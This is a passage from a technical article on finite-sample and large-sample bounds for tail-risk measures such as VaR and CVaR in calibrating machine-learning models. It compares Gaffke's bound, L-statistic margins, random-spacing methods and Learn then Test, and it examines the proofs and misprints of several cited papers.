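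More data reduce the dependence on B. The weight on B in the Thomas and Learned-Miller bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with 50,000 cases and B = 100, that term would still contribute about 5.5. The minimum that no method can avoid shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, and would be about 0.06.

### Choosing a largest loss

The best source for B is the definition of the loss. The share of objects missed in a photograph cannot exceed 1, and an insurer's payment cannot exceed the limit in the policy. The largest loss in the sample is not a safe substitute. If a model has a loss of 100 on 0.5% of cases and 0 on the rest, about 8% of random samples of 500 cases will contain only zeros. An analyst who set B to the maximum of such a sample would report a 0.9-CVaR of zero, when the true value is 5.

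If the loss has no natural limit, the analyst can cap it by recording every loss above B as exactly B. The guarantee then holds only for the capped score. In the parcel example, the second model is 1,000 minutes wrong on 5% of deliveries. Capping errors at 60 minutes lowers its 0.9-CVaR from 505 minutes to about 35, and customers given a valid bound of, say, 40 minutes on the capped score would have no idea of the real delays. The cap does no harm if losses above B are no worse than B, for instance because the customer receives a full refund after an hour and cares about nothing else.

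A naturally bounded score can be uninformative in the same way. If a driving system's loss is the share of objects missed, missing one pedestrian among ten objects gives a loss of 0.1, the same as missing one bench. The score has a maximum because it leaves out how much harm each miss causes.

An analyst who has to cap the loss should also report an upper bound on the share of cases that reach the cap. Whether a case reaches the cap is a yes/no loss, so this bound requires no further assumption about the size of losses. It bounds how often the capped loss understates the harm, but not by how much.

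### What assumptions about the tail buy

The alternative to assuming a largest possible loss is to assume something about how quickly large losses become rare. Suppose the analyst knows that the mean squared loss is at most K. A hidden loss M with probability ε must then satisfy εM² ≤ K, so its contribution to the mean, εM, is at most √(Kε). This bound goes to zero as ε does, so the impossibility proof no longer works.

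Since x − b ≤ x²/(4b) for every x, the mean excess over any cap b is at most K/(4b). The analyst can therefore bound the CVaR of the losses capped at b and add K/(4b(1−β)) to get a bound for the uncapped losses. If K = 1 and b = 10, this adds 0.25 at β = 0.9. For the 500-loss sample, the resulting CVaR bound is about 1.6, compared with 7.1 for a known largest loss of 100, even though the losses now have no maximum.

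The improvement comes entirely from K, which cannot be confirmed from the sample. The mean squared loss is a mean, so the impossibility result applies to it too. The sample's mean squared loss is 0.02, but a loss of a million in one case out of 10,000 would raise the true value to 100 million and usually leave the sample unchanged. The bound is no longer distribution-free, because it holds for every distribution that satisfies the assumption but may fail badly for others.

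Published results make different assumptions about the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers sub-Gaussian losses, whose tails shrink at least as fast as a normal curve's, and its formulas depend on that curve's scale. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) uses the ordinary sample CVaR for light tails. For heavy tails, it assumes a limit on a moment, such as the mean squared loss, and truncates the data.

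Kagrecha and colleagues also use a truncated estimate. They require a continuous loss distribution and a limit K on the mean of |X|ᵖ for some p above 1, which allows very heavy tails. Their theorem shows that the estimate's error shrinks as the sample grows, but the constants in the error bound are too large for it to be useful with most calibration samples. With p = 2, K = 1 and β = 0.9, guaranteeing an error below 0.5 with 95% probability takes a truncation point of 40 and about 14.7 million cases.

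They call their algorithms "distribution oblivious" because users don't have to supply p or K. The truncation point grows with the sample size n, but more slowly than √n. The guarantee doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because it holds only once the sample exceeds a size that depends on the unknown p and K. Users can't tell from the data whether a sample of 500 cases, or even 5 million, is large enough.

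## Tighter bounds and what they give up

A curve that bounds every quantile-based risk measure at once is looser than necessary for an analyst who reports only one or two. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that the failure probability δ covers all the measures together, so the bound on any single measure usually fails with probability much lower than δ.

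Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with n = 500 and δ = 0.05. The bound on the mean from the DKW curve is about 0.053 above the sample mean. The sample mean has a standard deviation of only 0.013, so this bound fails in about 2 samples per 100,000, while δ allows 5,000. A margin of 0.021 would have been enough to keep the failure rate at δ.

Intervals for the mean that are computed from a DKW band are also wider than necessary in small samples. *Exact, narrow and fast* compares intervals for the mean of a variable with three possible values. With 30 cases and a nominal coverage of 95%, Anderson's interval, which is computed from a DKW band, covers the true mean at least 99.1% of the time. Gaffke's interval, which is designed for the mean alone, covers it at least 95.4% of the time and is 37% narrower.

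An analyst can recover some of this lost precision in two ways. The first is to estimate the chosen measure directly and add a margin based on the normal distribution, but the resulting bound is no longer guaranteed to hold at any particular sample size. The second is to weight the sorted losses by random spacings. This keeps a finite-sample guarantee for some measures, though the arguments below do not establish one for all measures.

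### Adding a normal margin to an L-statistic

Chen and colleagues start from the sample version of the risk measure. Let Ψ(p) be the total weight that ψ gives to quantile levels up to p. The estimate is

R̂ = Σᵢ [Ψ(i/n) − Ψ((i−1)/n)] · X(i).

A weighted sum of sorted observations like this is called an L-statistic. For the mean, every loss has weight 1/n. For CVaR, losses below the β level have weight zero and each loss above it has weight 1/(n(1−β)).

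In large samples R̂ is approximately normal around the true risk. The upper bound is therefore

R̂ + z · σ̂/√n,

where z is the 1−δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, or 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The variance comes from

σ² = ∬ ψ(F(x)) ψ(F(y)) [F(min(x, y)) − F(x)F(y)] dx dy,

with the sample CDF in place of F. For CVaR, this reduces to a formula that fits in one line of code:

σ̂² = Var(max(Xᵢ, X(⌈nβ⌉))) / (1−β)².

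The analyst replaces every loss below the sample VaR with the sample VaR, takes the variance of the resulting n numbers, and divides it by (1−β)².

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula explains why this works. It expresses CVaR as the minimum of a function of t, reached at t = VaR. Near the minimum, a small error in t barely changes the function's value, so uncertainty about VaR has almost no effect. The remaining error is the sampling error in the mean of (X − VaR)₊. This variable has the same variance as max(X, VaR) because the two differ by a constant.

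Anyone coding the general formula should work from the integral. Chen and colleagues also print it as a sum over pairs of ranks, but the sum omits the gaps between neighbouring losses, so it gives the same σ̂ for every model. At one point their text leaves out the division by √n, although their algorithm includes it.

### What the normal margin requires

The theorem behind the margin has several conditions:

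- The calibration losses are independent draws from one distribution and lie in a bounded interval.
- The loss CDF is continuous and strictly increasing.
- The weight ψ is bounded and has no jumps, except at levels that matter for a negligible set of losses.

CVaR meets the condition on ψ, but VaR does not because it puts all its weight on one point. Chen and colleagues treat VaR separately and estimate its variance by the bootstrap, which recomputes the VaR estimate on many resamples of the data.

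Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that coverage approaches at least 1−δ as n tends to infinity. The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that the guarantees hold for finite samples and need no assumptions about the model or the process that generates the data. The theorem places no restrictions on the language model, but it restricts the losses, and it gives no coverage figure for a finite sample, such as 500 or 5,000 cases.

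The continuity condition can also fail in the intended use. Chen and colleagues let a model decline to answer and give each refusal a loss of 0, so the loss CDF jumps at 0 whenever the model declines some prompts. This probably has little effect on CVaR at a high level, which gives no weight to the lowest losses.

Rare failures are more dangerous because a calibration sample can miss them entirely. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on one case in 1,000 and almost no loss on the rest, so that its 0.9-CVaR is about 0.01. About 61% of calibration samples of 500 cases contain no failure. In those samples, the estimate and its margin are both close to zero, so the bound is below the true CVaR. Spreading the losses slightly to make the CDF continuous would not change this. A much larger sample would solve the problem for this model, but no sample size is large enough for every loss distribution,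 because failures can always be rare enough to be absent from most samples.

Ordinary normal intervals for the mean have the same weakness. In the comparison with three possible values and 30 cases, the standard normal interval was about 12% narrower than Gaffke's on average, but for some distributions it covered the true mean only 31% of the time.

The normal margin is most attractive when the sample is large and contains many failures. Chen and colleagues compared three methods in their toxicity experiment with 6,000 calibration prompts, and the normal margin came closest to the target risk.

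### Weighting losses by random spacings

The second approach starts from an inequality that holds for every sample. Each sorted calibration loss X(i) can be written as F⁻¹(U(i)), where U(1), …, U(n) are sorted uniform draws. Set U(0) = 0, U(n+1) = 1 and X(n+1) = B, the largest possible loss. The quantile function never falls as p rises, so between U(i−1) and U(i) it is at most X(i). Multiplying by ψ and integrating gives

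R(F) ≤ Σᵢ X(i) · ∫ψ(p) dp,

where i runs from 1 to n+1 and each integral runs from U(i−1) to U(i).

For the mean, the weights are the spacings Dᵢ = U(i) − U(i−1), which are the lengths of the n+1 pieces from cutting a stick of length 1 at n random points. Every division of the stick is equally likely, so the lengths follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, and each piece has an average length of 1/(n+1).

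The analyst knows the losses but not the true spacings, since computing them would require F. The random-spacing method replaces them with simulated ones:

1. Draw n fresh uniform numbers and sort them.
2. Use their spacings to weight the observed losses and B, and record the weighted sum.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the value that a share 1−δ of the recorded sums do not exceed.

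Step 2 breaks the link between losses and spacings. In a lucky sample, the true U(i) are low, so the losses are low and the last piece of the stick, which gives the weight on B, is long. Fresh spacings don't depend on the sample.

For example, when two calibration losses are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the weighted sum averages 0.75 with the true spacings and 0.67 with fresh ones, while the true mean is 0.5. The inequality holds with certainty only for the true spacings. With fresh spacings, each risk measure needs its own proof that the reported value is high enough.

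The proof is easy for VaR because all the weight goes to a single loss, the first whose simulated level reaches β. Losses later in the sorted list are never lower, so the simulated outcomes have the same order whatever the loss values are. The reported value is therefore exactly the order statistic given by the binomial formula, and using random spacings does not change it.

### Gaffke's bound on the mean

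For the mean, the random-spacing method gives a bound that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 as a test. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent and non-negative with means of at most 1, and let D₀, …, Dₙ be random spacings. Gaffke's statistic is the probability, over the spacings alone, that ΣZᵢDᵢ is at most 1. He conjectured that it is a valid p-value, meaning that it is δ or less with probability at most δ.

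A p-value for this hypothesis gives an upper bound on the mean loss. To test whether the mean could be as high as m, let Zᵢ = (B − Xᵢ)/(B − m), which has a mean of at most 1 if the mean loss is m or more. Rearranging shows that ΣZᵢDᵢ is at most 1 exactly when the weighted sum ΣXᵢDᵢ + B·D₀ is at least m. The test therefore rules out every m that the weighted sum reaches with probability δ or less, so the bound is the sum's 1−δ quantile.

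With one observation, the conjecture is Markov's inequality. The statistic is 1/Z when Z is above 1, and Z reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. When every loss is 0 or 1, the weighted sum has a Beta distribution and the bound is the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound. The general case stayed open for 21 years. Vlassis and Thomas proved it in full in 2026, according to *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026). Their theorem covers every sample size and requires independent observations, which need not share a distribution.

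Ming and colleagues give a lemma that any distribution of a non-negative variable with mean 1 is a mixture of distributions that each have at most two possible values. Because Gaffke's statistic never rises when an observation rises, to prove the claim it is enough to check it for independent variables with at most two possible values each. But each of the n variables can have its own pair of values, so this still leaves a very large family of cases to check.

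Gaffke's bound is much tighter than one from a curve. For the ten photographs, with δ = 0.05, it is 0.467, compared with 0.569 for the better of the two curves and 0.587 for the simple Hoeffding formula. When every calibration loss is 0, Gaffke's bound equals B(1 − δ^(1/n)). No valid bound on the mean can then be lower, by the same argument used to find the minimum for CVaR bounds.

Ming and colleagues prove that the width of the two-sided Gaffke interval approaches that of the usual normal interval as the sample grows. For the mean, an analyst with a large sample can therefore get an interval about as narrow as the normal one, with a guarantee that holds at every sample size.

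Ming and colleagues also show that Gaffke's test can be improved. For two observations, they construct a valid test whose p-value is never higher than Gaffke's and is sometimes lower. They extend the result to larger samples, but there the improvement affects only exceptional sets of data, and they say it does not currently give a generally useful tighter interval.

Any bound ranks possible samples from best to worst. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) proves that no valid bound with the same ranking as Gaffke's can be tighter. The proof covers lower bounds for non-negative quantities with no upper limit, which corresponds to losses with a known maximum but no known minimum. It therefore leaves open whether knowing that losses cannot be negative would allow a tighter bound.

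The bound is easy to compute for ordinary values of δ such as 0.05, because a few thousand simulated sums are enough to estimate the 95% point accurately. Very small values require many more. An analyst who divides a δ of 0.05 among 500 thresholds needs the 99.99% point, and estimating a tail probability of 0.0001 to within about 10% takes around a million simulated sums. *Exact, narrow and fast* gives a numerical method that avoids simulation and takes less than a millisecond for data with a few distinct values.

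### The same bound from a Bayesian argument

In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) derived the same calculation in a different way, before the proof of Gaffke's conjecture. Bayesian quadrature estimates an integral when the function is known at only a few points. The user starts with a prior distribution over possible functions and updates it on the observed values. The mean loss is the integral of the quantile function, and each calibration loss is a value of that function at an unknown level between 0 and 1.

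Snell and Griffiths avoid choosing a prior by taking the worst quantile function that fits the observed losses. The quantile levels of those losses are unknown, so they use random spacings between levels as the weights in a sum of losses. They prove that, for any prior and given the observed losses, the probability that the mean loss is at most b is at least the probability that this weighted sum is at most b.

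This is a statement about what to believe after seeing one calibration sample, whereas the guarantees in earlier sections are about how often a bound fails over repeated samples. Snell and Griffiths prefer statements about one sample because that is all a user has. They also relate their method to conformal risk control, which compares the target α with the average of the weighted sum instead of a high quantile. For the ten photographs, the average is 3/11, or 0.273, and the 95% point is 0.467.

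The theorem holds for "any prior" only if seeing the losses does not change the user's beliefs about their quantile levels, and a user with a strong prior would break that assumption. Suppose a user is certain that losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the mean is 0.5, and then observes losses of 0.1 and 0.2. The user should remain certain that the mean is 0.5. But the weighted sum is at most 0.4 with probability one half, so the theorem would require the user to assign a probability of at least 50% to the mean being no more than 0.4.

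This objection does not invalidate the reported bound, which is numerically equal to Gaffke's. The theorem of Vlassis and Thomas therefore gives it an ordinary guarantee over repeated calibration samples, whatever the user believes.

### A proved bound for CVaR

Gaffke's bound also gives a finite-sample bound on CVaR. As in the previous section, the analyst fixes a value t before seeing the calibration losses, then applies Gaffke's bound to the mean excess over t.

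The table uses the earlier sample of 450 zeros, 25 losses of 0.2 and 25 losses of 0.6, with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The sample CVaR is 0.4.

| Bound on the 0.9-CVaR | B = 1 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 0.82 | 55 |
| Mean excess over t = 0.2, sharper Hoeffding | 0.57 | 7.1 |
| Mean excess over t = 0.2, Gaffke | 0.49 | 6.4 |
| Random spacings applied directly to CVaR | 0.49 | 6.4 |
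| L-statistic with a normal margin | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At B = 1, the proved bound from Gaffke's method is as tight as the normal margin, although a less suitable t would loosen it to 0.53 (t = 0) or 0.62 (t = 0.6). At B = 100, the normal margin stays at 0.50 because B does not appear in its formula. No valid bound could be so low, since even 500 losses of zero would require a bound of about 6.0. (The ties in this sample also put it outside the conditions of the theorem on L-statistics.)

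Each simulated set of spacings defines a loss distribution, and its CVaR is the minimum over t of t + E[(X − t)₊]/(1−β). The direct bound in the fourth row can therefore never be higher than the Gaffke-based bound for any fixed t. It uses the best t for each simulated distribution instead of one t chosen in advance, and Gaffke's theorem does not cover this. Optimizing t this way makes little difference in this sample because t = 0.2 was already a good choice.

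### Spectral Conformal Risk Control

*Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (CVPR 2026) applies random spacings directly to spectral risk measures, which are those whose weight ψ never falls as p rises. They include the mean and CVaR, but not VaR or the VaR-interval. One example puts 95% of the weight on the mean and 5% on the 0.9-CVaR, for users who care mostly about average performance but want some protection against bad cases.

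The method simulates 5,000 weighted sums for each threshold and counts how many are at or below the target α. To allow for simulation error, it computes a Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the true share and accepts the threshold if that limit is at least 1−δ. By the main theorem, the risk at the selected threshold is at most α with probability at least 1−γ over the simulation, where γ is 0.001 in the experiments.

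That guarantee is suspiciously strong, because it leaves no room for an unlucky calibration sample. It is this strong because the theorem assumes draws based on the true spacings. The software instead uses fresh spacings, independent of the calibration data. According to the paper, this substitution "affects only numerical approximation, not the logical form of the guarantees".

A simple example shows otherwise. Suppose a model fails on 30% of cases, with a loss of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its true mean loss is 0.30. A sample of ten calibration cases contains no failures 2.8% of the time. Whenever that happens, the software accepts a target of 0.29 for the mean loss, even after its allowance for simulation error. The method therefore certifies a false claim in about 2.8% of calibration samples. This rate is within δ = 0.05 but far above 0.001, and running more simulations would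 not reduce it.

Gaffke's theorem supplies the correct guarantee for the mean, with failure probability δ over calibration samples. The paper's theorem does not establish a guarantee for the implemented method on other spectral measures.

An analyst can get a proved bound on one of these mixtures by using a fixed t. According to the paper, every spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For the 95/5 mixture, the analyst can define a new loss for each case, 0.95X + 0.05(t + 10(X − t)₊). The mean of this new loss is at least as high as the mixture for any t. The new loss also has a known maximum, so Gaffke's bound on its mean is a valid bound on the mixture.

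### Counting test losses between calibration losses

Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control (OQRC), from Shi and colleagues, is a version of the random-spacing method for a finite batch of m future cases. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n+1 bins, and the method is based on how many of the m future losses fall into each bin.

If all n+m losses are independent draws from one distribution, every ordering of them is equally likely, so every possible list of bin counts has probability n!m!/(n+m)!. With n = m = 2, there are six possible lists, each with probability 1/6.

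The method draws lists of counts at random. For each list, it moves every test loss to the top of its bin, which can only raise the loss, and computes the risk measure of the resulting m losses. The bound is the 1−δ quantile of these results. As m grows, the shares of test losses in the bins approach random spacings. With m = 1, the average of the results is again the quantity that conformal risk control compares with α.

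Shi and colleagues claim that the bound holds with probability at least 1−δ for any quantile-based risk measure and any sample size. But as the first section explained, their proof concerns the test batch rather than the population.

The proof ranks all possible lists of counts by the risk they lead to, given the calibration losses, and then treats the rank of the true list as uniformly distributed. The rank would be uniform if the ranking were fixed, because each list is equally likely on average over calibration samples. But the ranking can depend on the calibration losses, and the true counts depend on them too, because wide bins tend to contain more test losses than narrow ones.

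The case n = m = 2 can be checked by hand when losses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the risk measure is the mean. The two calibration losses are a and b, with a < b.

| Test losses below a, between a and b, above b | Mean after moving losses up | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | a | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (a + b)/2 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 0 | b | 3 or 4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | (a + 1)/2 | 3 or 4 |
| 0, 1, 1 | (b + 1)/2 | 5 |
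| 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 6 |

Two test losses between a and b have rank three only when b is closer to a than to 1. The middle bin is then narrow, so both losses are unlikely to fall in it. The list with one loss below a and one above b has rank three only when the top bin is narrower than the middle one, which also makes that list less likely.

Given a and b, these two lists have probabilities (b − a)² and 2a(1 − b). Averaging over the samples in which each has rank three gives 1/48 and 1/24. The true list therefore has rank three with probability 1/16, not 1/6.

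This breaks a step of the proof. At a nominal level of 0.5, the bound is the third-lowest value, and the proof requires the true list to have rank three or lower with probability at least 0.5. The actual probability is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/16, or about 0.40. The bound still holds in this case, because moving each loss to the top of its bin adds enough slack to make up for the error. The mean of the two test losses is at or below the bound with probability 0.625.

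So the example refutes the argument but not the claim. The paper's guarantee on the average risk has a similar gap, since its proof uses the true counts while the method uses independently drawn ones. In the same example, the two averages are 0.75 and 0.67. Both exceed the true mean of 0.5, so the conclusion holds here too, even though the proof wrongly assumes that the two averages are equal.

VaR avoids this problem. The VaR of a batch is one of its sorted losses, and the bound depends only on which bin that loss falls into. Higher bins always have higher tops, so the ranking is the same for every calibration sample and the proof holds. With 500 calibration cases, 500 test cases, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the bound for the batch is about X(465), slightly higher than the population bound of X(462) to allow for an unrepresentative batch.

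For the mean, Gaffke's theorem covers the limit of very large batches. For CVaR, Shi and colleagues prove separately, without the faulty step, that for a fixed batch size the bound approaches the best possible one as n grows, with an error proportional to 1/√n. Their proof requires the loss to have a density that is positive and finite throughout its range. These arguments give OQRC a large-sample guarantee for CVaR, as the L-statistic method has. An analyst who needs a finite-sample guarantee on the population CVaR can use Gaffke's bound with a fixed t.

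### How OQRC performed in tests

Besides the MS-COCO test described earlier, Shi and colleagues tried the method on marking polyps in images of the gut and labelling emotions in Go Emotions comments, again with the share of missed pixels or labels as the loss. Each of 1,000 trials per task used 200 calibration cases and 500 test cases, with a target of α = 0.4 and a confidence level of 90%. These are the results for the 0.8-CVaR, where the gap is the average distance between the CVaR on test data and the target:

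| Dataset | Method | Share of trials within the target | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | Truncated Berk-Jones | 1.000 | 0.324 |
| | L-statistic | 0.844 | – |
| | OQRC | 0.935 | 0.120 |
| MS-COCO | Truncated Berk-Jones | 1.000 | 0.325 |
| | L-statistic | 0.841 | – |
| | OQRC | 0.959 | 0.082 |
| Go Emotions | Truncated Berk-Jones | 1.000 | 0.336 |
| | L-statistic | 0.844 | – |
| | OQRC | 0.925 | 0.139 |

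For the VaR-interval from 0.85 to 0.95, OQRC met the target in 90.4% to 93.7% of trials, so it reached its nominal 90% in every test in the main comparison. This is encouraging for a method whose proof is incomplete. OQRC's tighter bounds also made the predictions more useful. On Go Emotions, the model listed an average of 5.4 emotions per comment under OQRC and 11.1 under the truncated Berk-Jones bound.

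Shi and colleagues attribute the coverage above 90% to the loss being discrete, which violates the conditions of their large-sample result. In a synthetic test with continuous losses, coverage approached the nominal level as the calibration sample grew.

They conclude that the L-statistic method "fails to achieve valid quantile risk control" and report no gap for it. This is too harsh, because the trials measured risk on batches of 500 test cases, while the L-statistic margin is designed for the population. By a normal approximation, a bound with exactly 90% coverage for the population would hold for only about 86% of such batches. The L-statistic method reached about 84%, so most of its shortfall probably comes from measuring risk on batches. Replacing 1/√n in its margin with √(1/n + 1/m), where m is the number of test cases, would account for this and widen the margin by 18%.

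The comparison with Berk-Jones may also exaggerate OQRC's advantage. On MS-COCO, a gap of 0.325 from the target of 0.4 means the test CVaR averaged 0.075. With 200 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, a rough calculation puts the truncated Berk-Jones bound at about 0.3 or less for losses with that CVaR, so the method should have selected a threshold with a CVaR closer to the target. The reported gap would make sense if the experiment divided δ among several hundred thresholds, as Snell and colleagues did in their tests. The division is unnecessary here because the share of missed objects never falls as the threshold rises. If the experiment did divide δ, part of OQRC's improvement comes from avoiding that division, which the Berk-Jones method could also do.

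## Choosing a model or threshold under a tail limit

The bounds so far apply to a model whose settings the analyst fixed before looking at the calibration losses. Analysts often have several models or hundreds of thresholds and want to keep whichever looks best. If they use the same calibration sample to choose a candidate and to bound its risk, the bound can be false far more often than δ allows.

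### The luckiest of many candidates

Suppose all the candidates are equally good. Each one's losses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its true 0.9-VaR is 0.9. The analyst computes the bound X(462) from 500 losses for each candidate and reports the one with the lowest bound. If the candidates' losses are independent of one another, the Beta distribution gives these results:

| Candidates | Chance that the lowest bound is below 0.9 | Median of the lowest bound |
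|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.923 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.904 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.890 |
| 500 | over 99.99% | 0.882 |

Each bound still fails only 3.9% of the time, but the lowest of 100 bounds fails almost every time. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) describe the same problem when developers tune a model for the best average score. The best-scoring setting may come out ahead because of sampling variation, especially when data are scarce.

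Thresholds on a single model usually share their calibration cases, so their bounds tend to fail together and choosing among them does less harm. If 500 neighbouring thresholds gave identical losses, the choice would do no harm. But the analyst rarely knows how much the failures overlap, so a guarantee has to allow for the worst case.

One solution is to choose the candidate on half of the data and bound its risk on the other half. With 250 cases left for the bound, the analyst reports X(234), which covers 93.2% of future losses on average, compared with 92.2% for X(462) out of 500. If the bound exceeds the target α, however, the analyst has no fresh data to test another candidate on.

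### Dividing δ among the candidates

To use all the data both to choose among m candidates and to bound the chosen one's tail loss, the analyst can give each candidate's bound a failure probability of δ/m. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is δ. All m bounds therefore hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the analyst can pick any candidate for any reason.

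For the 0.9-VaR with 500 cases and δ = 0.05, the division has this effect:

| Candidates | δ for each | Loss reported as the bound | Average share of future losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | X(462) | 92.2% |
| 10 | 0.005 | X(467) | 93.2% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | X(472) | 94.2% |
| 500 | 0.0001 | X(474) | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | X(478) | 95.4% |

Increasing the number of candidates from one to 500 moves the bound by only 12 places. Even with 10,000 candidates, the exact method gives the same loss as the DKW inequality does with one.

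Dividing the error probability among the candidates raises the minimum sample size, and by more at high quantile levels. The analyst needs at least 29 cases to bound the 0.9-VaR of one candidate, and 88 to bound it for 500 candidates at once. For the 0.99-VaR, the minimum rises from 299 cases to 917.

Snell and colleagues use this division for their curves. They say in their appendix that it assumes independent candidates, but this is a mistake, because the chances of failure add up to at most δ however the candidates are related. If the candidates are independent, the division makes the bounds only slightly higher than they need to be. For example, if 500 independent bounds each fail with probability 0.0001, the chance of at least one failure is 4.9%, close to the 5% allowed. When failures tend to occur together, the true rate is lower and the bounds are higher than necessary by a larger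 margin.

### Scanning from the safest setting

The analyst can avoid the division if the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The share of missed objects has this property. At the lowest threshold, the classifier lists every category and misses nothing. Raising the threshold can only remove categories from the list, so the loss on a photograph never falls, and neither does the mean, VaR or CVaR.

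Bates and colleagues use this property in their method for risk-controlling prediction sets. In terms of a score threshold, it works as follows:

1. Fix α and start at the lowest threshold.
2. Compute an upper bound on the risk at that threshold, using the whole of δ.
3. If the bound is below α, move up to the next threshold. Otherwise, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

This needs no correction because the scan can end at an unsafe threshold, one whose true risk exceeds α, only if one particular bound fails. Let λ* be the lowest unsafe threshold on the list. To end at an unsafe threshold, the scan must accept λ*, which requires the bound there to be below α while the true risk is above α. The calibration sample does not affect which threshold is λ*, so this happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds are on the list.

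Bates and colleagues state their main theorem for the mean, but they note that the argument works for any risk that only rises or only falls as the threshold increases and has a valid bound at each threshold. VaR and CVaR meet these conditions, so for the 0.9-VaR with 500 cases, the analyst can use X(462) at every threshold instead of X(474).

The analyst must choose α before seeing the data, because lowering it repeatedly until the results look impressive changes λ* in response to the data and brings back the selection problem. The analyst must also stop at the first threshold that fails, even if a higher one would pass. A higher threshold can't pass after a failure when the bound is a fixed order statistic, because that bound never falls as the individual losses rise. But a bound that adapts to the variance, such as the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound, can rise above α and then drop below it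 again.

Bates and colleagues also assume that the most cautious setting has zero risk, so the scan starts at a safe threshold. Without such a setting, the first threshold may fail, and the analyst then cannot certify any on the list.

In Snell and colleagues' MS-COCO experiment, the loss penalises both missed categories and wrongly listed ones, so it can fall and then rise as the threshold increases. This rules out a scan, so they had to divide δ among the 500 thresholds.

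### Testing in an order fixed beforehand

Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends the idea to non-monotone losses and to candidates that differ in several settings at once. For each candidate, the analyst tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α and accepts the candidate only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

Each test produces a p-value, and a low p-value is evidence that the candidate is safe. One way to combine the tests is to divide δ among the candidates. Another is to order the candidates from most to least likely to be safe before seeing the calibration losses. The analyst then tests them in that order, each at the full δ, stops at the first whose p-value exceeds δ, and keeps all the earlier ones.

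The proof is almost the same as for the scan. To accept any unsafe candidate, the analyst must accept the earliest unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. The guarantee still holds under a bad order, but the search may reach an unsafe candidate early and stop before testing the good ones. The analyst can use training data to choose the order, but not the calibration losses.

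The result is a list of candidates that, with probability at least 1−δ, all meet the limit. The analyst can choose from the list by any other criterion, such as the shortest predictions or the lowest cost, without a further correction.

Learn then Test was originally a method for controlling the mean loss. *Quantile Learn-Then-Test* (Farzaneh, Park and Simeone, 2024) adapts it to quantiles and applies it to scheduling in radio networks, where an operator wants delay and throughput to meet their targets for a large enough share of users.

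For VaR, an exact test needs only a count. Let A be the number of calibration losses above α. If the β-VaR exceeds α, each loss has more than a 1−β chance of being above α, so a small A is evidence of safety. The p-value is

P(Bin(n, 1−β) ≤ A).

With n = 500 and β = 0.9, a candidate with 38 losses above α has a p-value of 0.039 and passes at δ = 0.05, while one with 39 has a p-value of 0.055 and fails. This test is equivalent to the X(462) rule, which passes a candidate when its 462nd smallest loss is at most α.

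Farzaneh and colleagues use a looser formula for the quantile bound. For the same n, β and δ, it gives X(484), so a candidate passes only if at most 16 losses exceed α. Even the DKW inequality allows 22. The formula contains an iterated logarithm, which is typical of bounds that stay valid however often an analyst checks a growing sample. An analyst who calibrates once doesn't need that protection and would do better with the binomial test.

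Two misprints in the paper could mislead someone who implements the method from it. The formula for the accepted list includes the first candidate that failed, and the inequality in the definition of the p-value is reversed. With the inequality as printed, a candidate whose bound is always above α would get a p-value of zero and pass. The proof uses the correct direction.

The analyst can also scan several ordered lists and divide δ among them. Suppose three models each have 500 thresholds and a loss that moves in one direction as the threshold rises. Scanning each model at δ/3 uses X(465), whereas dividing δ among all 1,500 combinations of model and threshold would require X(476).

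When each test is expensive or risky, the analyst may prefer to collect calibration cases gradually. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* replaces p-values with e-processes, which are running measures of evidence like the gambler's wealth in the Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound. The analyst can use the results so far to choose which candidates to test next and can stop early without losing the guarantee.

### How often the guarantees failed

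Snell and colleagues recorded how often their guarantees failed over 1,000 random splits of each dataset, with δ = 0.05. The table gives the highest failure rate among the methods they compared. A curve fails if it rises above the loss CDF at any point, even if the bound on the chosen risk measure still holds.

| Experiment | Bound on the risk measure failed | Whole curve failed |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, choosing among 500 thresholds | 0.1% | 0.7% |
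| CIFAR-100, one fixed threshold | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| Go Emotions, one fixed threshold | 0.5% | 4.3% |

With a fixed threshold, the truncated Berk-Jones curves had a failure rate not far below the 5% allowed, so the curves themselves were not especially conservative. The failure rates in the middle column are low because an average taken from a curve can still be a valid bound when the curve is too high at some quantile.

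Dividing δ among 500 thresholds probably explains much of the lower rate on MS-COCO, since neighbouring thresholds tend to fail together. But the experiments used different datasets, so the comparison does not isolate this effect. The rates are also imprecise, because 0.1% is a single failure in 1,000 trials and the trials reused the same cases in different splits.

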